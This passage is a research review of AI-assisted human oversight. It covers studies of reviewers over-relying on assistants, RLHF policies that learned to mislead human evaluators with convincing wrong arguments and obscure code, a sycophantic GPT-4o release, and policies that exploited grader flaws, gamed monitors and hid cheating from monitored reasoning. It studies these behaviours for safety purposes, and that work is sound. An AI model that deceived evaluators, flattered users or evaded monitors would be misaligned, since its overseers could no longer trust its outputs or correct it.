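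The largest study is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items related to AI oversight. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether an AI model was being deceptive, and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

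The first comparison was between people and models working separately. Unassisted humans were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items, but both were wrong on 22%, a large covariance of about nine percentage points. Even so, the humans were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, which is more than a third of Sonnet's errors. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. So a person was a more independent check on either model than the other model was, at least when working without help.

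Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In "Top-N", Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply following the model. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything.

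The table compares how accurately people answer with and without this help. The figures for items the model gets right follow from the other results.

| | All items | Items the model gets right | Items the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Top-N assistance from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Unassisted, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
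| Subtask delegation from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. The share of items that both the humans and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. This is roughly what would happen if raters adopted the model's answer on 40% of items and answered the rest as before. That would give about 87% accuracy on the items the model gets right, which is between the two measured results.

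The safety plans are the closest match to the review that produces a training signal, because a rater who misjudges an unsafe plan in effect approves it. Unassisted raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. Raters missed 18.8% with Top-N assistance and 15.1% with subtask delegation. Assisted raters also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other candidates was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about emotional intelligence. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a better rationale or was the one most people would have found plausible. Subtask delegation had a different weakness. On questions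 about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly checked its answers instead of contributing their own.

Both methods also raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, where unassisted humans had done badly and the model had much knowledge that they lacked. But Top-N assistance lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant had no web search, although the version of the model that the researchers used for comparison did, so the loss may be due more to the missing search than to assistance in general.

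These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the results. Some datasets also had few raters. Only 11 people judged the safety plans without assistance, compared with 21 for Top-N and 43 for subtask delegation. The fall in accuracy on items the model got wrong is large and appears with both methods, so it is hard to dismiss, but the exact figures are less reliable.

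The assistants also proposed answers, whereas the assistant in AI-assisted review usually critiques an existing output. A wrong proposal gives the rater a reason to choose the wrong answer. A critic that misses a bug may only leave the reviewer without a warning, which could be less misleading. But if reviewers took the lack of a warning as reassurance, and this raised their miss rate by ten percentage points on both short and long programs in the earlier example, the joint miss rate would rise from 12% to 14.4%. We can't tell from Shi and colleagues' results how large this effect is.

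### Deferring when one does not know

People who use an assistant can outperform both the assistant and people working alone, even if they are not good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions, and a model answers 70 of the 100 correctly, including 21 of those 30. If the person answers the 30 themselves and copies the model on the rest, the team gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. This beats the model's 70 and the 47 or 48 the person would average by guessing on the other 70. But the person has caught none of the model's errors on those 70 unfamiliar questions. If a better model also answers the person's 30 correctly, the person no longer improves the score.

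*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people's tendency to use what they know and otherwise trust the model explains some of the early optimism about AI-assisted oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues gave some of the credit to participants who cross-examined the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when the conversation went beyond a single exchange. A replication showed the same pattern. This does not prove that cross-examination failed, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but it makes Recchia and colleagues' simpler explanation plausible.

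In an experiment with 192 online participants, Recchia and colleagues used questions they expected to be hard for non-specialists, to limit the role of prior knowledge. Participants could consult a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right, and they knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. A model's arguments can therefore help people correct its wrong answers if they also see the case against those answers.

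In another experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers after this research, including the wrong ones. This is worrying because a developer might reasonably expect reviewers to judge an answer more reliably after looking it up. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested, and that little can be concluded from them about the promise of AI-assisted oversight in general.

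### What the assistant shows

If people rely too much on an assistant's conclusion, it may help to show them something else. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The assistant was an AI model that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, judged it and estimated its own confidence. The researchers could show raters any part of this.

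On its own, this model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted humans. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the humans did better, with 71.3% correct against the model's 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on these sentences, where people could contribute most and the assistant was most likely to mislead them. They compared nine versions of the assistant with no assistance, using different raters for each condition, with an average of about 72 per condition.

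Over-reliance here means doing worse with the assistant than without it on sentences that the assistant judged wrongly. Raters over-relied on the assistant when they saw its overall judgement with either its evidence and reasoning or a confidence score. Warnings that the assistant could be wrong did not prevent this. Showing the judgement alone led to no statistically significant over-reliance. The displays that caused the most over-reliance also helped the most when the assistant was right. On those sentences, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement reached 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Over the whole set, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

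A display of only the search results and selected quotations worked better, and was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant judged correctly, and stayed about the same on those it judged wrongly, at 64.0% compared with 61.5%. This is good evidence that assistance can help people without making them repeat the assistant's mistakes. Raters still had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

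Two other displays avoided over-reliance but gave no clear benefit. One showed search results without selected quotations, and the other showed AI arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. An assistant that nobody reads does no harm when it is wrong, so checking only for harm is not enough.

Jain and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rater by accepting the AI model's verdict when it was confident and asking people about the other 280 sentences. Accuracy was 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw the evidence, both better than the AI model alone. Some of that difference may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round in which many raters had more experience. With unassisted raters from a still later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

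Combining AI and human judgments also leaves a gap, because no person checks the sentences the AI model is confident about. The figures imply that the model misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. After people with evidence judged the uncertain sentences, about three quarters of the remaining mistakes were confident AI judgments that the system had accepted automatically. Some of these mistakes were rejections of accurate sentences rather than missed false claims, but a policy rewarded by such a system could learn from any false claims that the AI rater confidently accepted.

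People's unassisted accuracy on the full set also rose, from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then the evidence display no longer gave a significant improvement, and the full display, with judgements and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without an assistant. A developer would therefore need to keep retesting an assistant as reviewers gain experience.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the opposite trend in the oversight of AI agents. They argue that people who approve a machine's work for long periods lose attention and skill, and that training on their hasty approvals could reward work that is easy to skim. This does not directly conflict with Jain and colleagues' results, because the position paper reports no new measurements and Jain and colleagues' raters worked in sessions of an hour or a few hours.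 Practice at checking facts could improve people's judgement even if months of approving an agent's plans weakened it.

### Critiques of code

The best-known study of assistants that write critiques is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the closest to the review this report describes. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to find problems in code. Much of the test material was code with subtle bugs that contractors had inserted deliberately. The contractors could consult an AI critic as they inserted the bugs, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

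Even so, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library or faced bugs that were hard to find. An assistant could plausibly make up for these weaknesses.

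The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The researchers could make it list more problems, which caught more real bugs but also produced more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT made more spurious complaints than people alone but fewer than the critic alone. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors, and contained fewer false claims than the critic's own critiques at the same level of comprehensiveness. Fewer false claims clearly improve a training signal, because a reviewer who believes in an invented bug may reject a correct program.

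But the teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, possibly because of how the contractors worked. They started with the critic's comments already filled in, and they often kept or deleted these comments but less often added new ones. People seem to have mainly removed false alarms and found few of the bugs that the critic had missed. If so, the human miss rate on those bugs was high, but it can't be calculated from this comparison, which covers all bugs together. Contractors might also have found more bugs if they had been required to search the code before seeing the critique.

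CriticGPT also found errors in work that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the critiques did not necessarily make people four times as good at finding problems. But the result shows that an assistant can point reviewers to errors that had entered the training data as good examples.

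McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal test would also compare policies trained on feedback from human reviewers with and without critiques. That test was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better policy. They noted that the assumption could fail if critics removed some human biases but introduced consistent new ones.

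## Training on human approval, with and without an assistant

A simpler experiment than the one McAleese and colleagues had in mind leaves out the assistant. It trains a policy on some form of human approval, then asks people to judge outputs from before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025). They found that people approved far more of the wrong outputs after training. Other researchers have since found serious problems with the training setup.

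### Judging outputs from before and after training

The first task, reading comprehension, used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The policy, a Deepseek-Coder model of the same size, wrote a Python program for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

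They trained the question-answering policy in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was task-specific and learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was general and learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

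All three rewards were therefore proxies for human judgement. People judged the policy's outputs only after training, so whatever it had learned about scoring well on a proxy had to carry over to evaluators whose verdicts it had never received.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators had an AI assistant. They earned more for correct judgements, never saw the same question twice, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

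| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, by 23.5 with the general one, and by 18.3 on APPS. Correctness barely changed. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

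Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rate could not have risen only because questions with easily spotted errors dropped out. The comparison is especially clear on QuALITY, where each question had only two options, so the policy must have chosen the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. On APPS, a program could be wrong in a different way after training, so the policy may have dropped a visible bug and kept a hidden one.

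Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming), so the effect was not due to a gullible few. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. The evaluators also kept trying. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

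### How the errors became more convincing

Before training, the question-answering policy often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more relevant and its arguments were consistent. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

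One programming problem was to decide whether a cinema clerk could give everyone in a queue the right change. The untrained policy's program accessed the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and an evaluator could see that this might cause a crash. The trained policy's program avoided that mistake but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests that the evaluator wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which resembled the tests the policy had learned to pass.

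As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, and people judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions used in the main study. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the proxy rewards. On QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The smaller rise in false positives under the same kind of training is good evidence that the imperfect proxy rewards caused most of the effect.

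Rewarding correctness does not always keep errors visible, though. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The reward did not include human approval, so errors can also become harder to catch simply because the reward does not favor clear writing. A rise in missed errors after training is therefore weak evidence of selection for approval unless the experiment includes a control like Wen and colleagues'.

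Kirchner and colleagues also trained the model to write wrong solutions that would fool a small AI verifier. Solutions from later rounds of training seemed harder for people to judge, which would support the idea that tricks learned against a proxy also work on humans. But this result came from a pilot with design flaws.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that arise from ordinary selection during training, at least in models like these.

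### Missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to build on this experiment. When they reran the published code on QuALITY, they reproduced the pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy, but they also found that the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before this training, the model chose B 88.5% of the time.

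*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post in ICLR's blog-post track, reports that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question. In about 88% of cases it was not, so the policy usually had to guess.

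The reward models had even less information. During the policy's training, they received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned to score arguments without the story. Neither model could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though they could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded good.

Together, these two faults could produce the original result. If the reward doesn't favour right answers, training selects only on the argument, so the arguments become more persuasive while accuracy stays about the same. The policy also couldn't have learned to answer correctly, because it rarely saw the relevant part of the story. This is a more extreme version of the earlier worked example in which correct outputs were rare.

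The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might write dense code to stay within the limit, or complicated code to cover requirements it could not see, and either could make programs harder to read. But in the forum version of their post, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS.

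### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments, QuALITY with the general reward model. To give both the policy and the reward model the full story, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

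This shows that RLHF with a general reward model can make a policy much more accurate on this task when both models have the information they need. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly mattered a great deal for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed that decline. This undercuts the post's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the decline.

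Chandna and colleagues also use a narrower test than the original study. They count reward hacking only when reward rises and accuracy falls, while Wen and colleagues looked for approval rising more than correctness. The narrower test would miss a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, even though that policy may be learning to argue better for its guesses.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation after the corrected training, which is the bigger limitation for the question of concentration. The model still got 28% of answers wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a person would have approved. People might have missed a larger share of the errors than before, as in the first worked example, or the errors could have become easier to spot.

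Chandna and colleagues think that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where developers normally use hired annotators and try to give both models enough information.

### The original authors' reply

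Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that they made the rewards flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed supervision, but never prompted the policy to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception, or directly rewarded deception. They therefore still consider the effect on human evaluators unintended. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real reviewers often have no time to check a long source. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to use it.

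The point about reviewers is partly right. It is dangerous to optimize for the approval of a reviewer who cannot check the source, and the same is true of a team with a joint blind spot, for the errors that fall within it. But the human evaluators in this study had the passage for three minutes, so a reward model with no passage had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The argument also doesn't explain why the policy should see only a tenth of the story. The original paper presented the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention these limits, so readers could not take them into account.

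The human measurements remain valid despite the criticism. People with access to the passage approved more of the wrong answers after training, and the truncation bugs cannot have caused this by confusing the evaluators. If the control used the same shortened stories, which seems likely, then missing information alone was not enough to make errors convincing, and the reward also had to favour persuasive arguments. The QuALITY experiments show that a policy trained against a grader that cannot check the facts can learn to mislead people who can check them but are in a hurry. The experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect would be if the policy could earn the same reward by being right.

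The APPS experiment is probably better evidence about ordinary training, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on how the program behaved. Its main weakness is that it used two easy automated tests in place of the reviewer. More careful reviewers might have produced a smaller effect.

### A production case

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the training and the reviews that failed to stop the release.

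The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

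Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It chose the users' approval over the experts' vague unease and began rolling out the model on 24 April. On 28 April, it started restoring the previous version.

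The A/B tests were not an independent check because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to please users would do well in the tests. The expert testers were closer to a hidden audit because their impressions were not used as a reward, but they had no measurement to weigh against the positive results.

The case is limited evidence about AI-assisted review because the ratings came from ordinary users without an assistant, and OpenAI changed several things at once without publishing a test of each one's effect. Sycophancy also differs from a hidden bug in that users could see the model agreeing with them, and many may have liked it without noticing that its advice was bad. Still, the case shows that a leading developer can optimize partly for approval, see approval rise, and release a worse model as a result. It also shows that broad,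 visible problems can be discovered within days of release, though a rare bug in otherwise good code might take much longer to find.

### Training on assisted verdicts

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains a policy on the verdicts of people helped by a critic or AI debaters and measures what those people miss before and after training. Researchers have trained policies through debate, for example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), but with an AI judge instead of a person.

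The closest experiment is older and gave people a different kind of help. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, so having them judge full summaries would have been very slow. The researchers split each book into about 200 short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. At each level, labelers compared two candidate summaries and the model learned from their choices. Above the lowest level, labelers read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book.

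This made judging more than 50 times faster, but labelers comparing higher summaries could not tell whether a lower summary contained a mistake. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. A labeler at the next level would see a proposal in the source material and could approve a summary that repeated it. Wu and colleagues' instructions added to the problem by telling labelers to judge a summary only against the text in front of them. The researchers considered letting labelers consult the book with the model's help, but decided that this would make the system and the task too complicated.

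The study also had two labelers read each of 40 popular novels and nonfiction books from 2020 in full, then rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. The largest model did significantly better after reinforcement learning than a version that had only imitated human-written summaries. Training on assisted verdicts therefore improved the summaries as judged by people who had read the books. But the model's summaries were still much worse than human ones on average. Ratings of full-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from one level to the next.

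One would expect that gap if labelers approved mistakes inherited from lower-level summaries. It doesn't show that training made such mistakes a larger share of the total, because Wu and colleagues did not count the mistakes that labelers missed before and after training. They also had no comparison policy trained on verdicts from people who had read the books. Training on all levels worked no better than training on only the first part of each book, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labelers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries, which may have made the feedback noisier, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance.

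In another early system, the model being trained supplied the help for raters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to answer questions and support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between two answers. The researchers trained the model on these preferences and repeated the cycle several times with new outputs and ratings.

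Raters considered 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. The quotations made checking quicker, and the software guaranteed that they were genuine. But the policy chose which evidence raters saw, and it could quote a misleading passage even from a reputable source. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Raters could mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, but otherwise they had only the policy's chosen quotation to judge by.

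## Which reviewing mistakes a model learns to use

A policy can learn to exploit a reviewing mistake only if it already produces outputs that trigger the mistake and the reviewer repeats it in similar circumstances. The weakness of GopherCite's raters could affect almost any question, but a policy can learn almost nothing from one rater's slip on one answer. What the policy learns must also apply to new tasks, or it has only memorised a few answers that happened to pass review. A good enough reviewer may make too few mistakes of this kind to matter.

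Four studies from October and November 2026 tested these conditions using rewards from AI models or automated checks, not people. They show how a policy learns from a grader's mistakes, but applying their results to a person reviewing with an AI assistant requires some inference.

### How often the policy makes the error

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy answered mathematics problems and an AI grader compared each answer with the correct one. Some graders of this kind accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the bare words "Thought process:". The researchers chose 14 kinds of empty answer like these. Before training, they measured how often each grader accepted each kind and how often the policy wrote it. Multiplying the two gives the exposure:

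$$\text{exposure}=P(\text{policy produces the error})\times P(\text{grader accepts it})$$

Suppose the policy writes one kind of empty answer 2% of the time and the grader accepts it 60% of the time. In a training step with 256 answers, this kind earns about three rewards. The grader accepts another kind 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time, so it earns about 0.7 rewards per step. In the main experiments, a kind of empty answer earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it became common. At these starting rates, the more frequent kind would earn 300 rewards in about 100 steps. The rarer kind would need more than 400 steps, and the runs lasted only 300.

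The policy learned to exploit at least one kind of empty answer in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the policy wrote it most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers used two kinds of empty answer, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had either a higher false-positive rate or a higher frequency. Exposure correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit first in all six.

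The selection formula does not account for this because it describes the end of training, when every possible output has had its full effect. Real training reinforces only the outputs it samples, so a flaw that the grader always accepts may go unused for a long time if the policy rarely produces it.

A grader with higher overall accuracy can still be easier to exploit. In the study, a fine-tuned version of one grader was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

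The empty answers were rare at first. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model were of any of the 14 kinds, so the researchers made them more common by fine-tuning the policy on data that included them. Three runs without this step showed no exploitation. That is fairly reassuring about lone braces, but less so about ordinary bugs such as the path-prefix mistake, which a policy may already write often enough for training to reinforce.

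### Why hard problems matter

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 fine-tuned main runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. GRPO, the training algorithm, offers an explanation because its scores are relative, here within groups of eight answers to the same problem. If the grader accepts a share *q* of a group, each accepted answer gets a score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the grader accepts only one answer in eight, that answer scores about 2.5. When it accepts five in eight, each accepted answer scores about 0.7. An empty answer that the grader wrongly accepts therefore has more than three times the effect when it is the only one accepted than when four others are accepted too. In the experiments, the effect was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

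The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which could explain some of the gap. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar effect with a different model on programming problems that had a loophole in the automated tests. Without monitoring, the policy learned to cheat in every run on the hard programming problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones. Both results are consistent with the earlier worked example, in which approved errors multiplied because correct outputs were rare. Developers want assistants mainly for work that people find hard to check, and much of that work is probably hard for the policy too.

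Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In four of the runs with two kinds of empty answer, the policy first exploited the kind with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four runs, the other kind had replaced it by the end. The average score rises as the first kind fills most of each group. Under Rad and colleagues' rule, only a kind that the grader accepts more often can then become more common. So an error that reviewers nearly always approve can become a problem late in training even if it was too rare to matter at the start.

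### Random and patterned mistakes

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of a reviewer's mistakes matters. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with rewards from automated tests that it could pass without solving the problem. An AI monitor examined each program and reduced the reward if it detected cheating. They used two realistic kinds of monitor, a probe that read Qwen3-4B's internal activity and a large language model prompted to act as a judge. They also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels.

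The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards help to explain why. A program that cheated earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it. Against a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating therefore earns

$$3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8$$

on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25, even after some wrongful penalties. The policy could not raise the 0.8 by cheating in a different way, because every way of cheating had the same chance of getting past the monitor. Against a realistic monitor, some ways of cheating work better than others, and training can find them.

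Random mistakes still do harm if there are enough of them. With a 70% accurate monitor, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so cheating scores higher. The realistic monitors did no better than this one, which suggests they lost much of their accuracy during training.

The policy learned to exploit both the judge and the probe. Against the judge, its cheating programs more often came with explanations and reassuring details, though each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same outputs to three other AI judges not used in training, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. So the policy had found weaknesses that several models shared.

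These results support the earlier point that a reviewer's consistent mistakes matter more than random ones. A reviewer can develop a consistent weakness by relying on one source of information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning before answering. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

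The share of cheating that someone would have missed by checking only the model's reasoning more than tripled from the start of the run to the end, so cheating became more concentrated where that reviewer couldn't see it. Signs of cheating also increased overall. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions. An assistant that relies on the policy's own account of its work could develop the same weakness.

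### Mistakes that carry over to new questions

A grader can make the same mistake every time and still have little effect on what the policy learns. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering raised the expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 new ones for testing.

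One of their artificial graders always accepted the same 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a calculation that no model could predict from the question. During training, the policy memorised many of the wrong answers that earned a reward, so the grader afterwards accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

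Ordinary AI graders showed a similar pattern. On training questions, a grader accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. For example, if a grader accepts the wrong date for one battle, the policy learns to give that date but learns almost nothing about which wrong dates the grader would accept for other battles.

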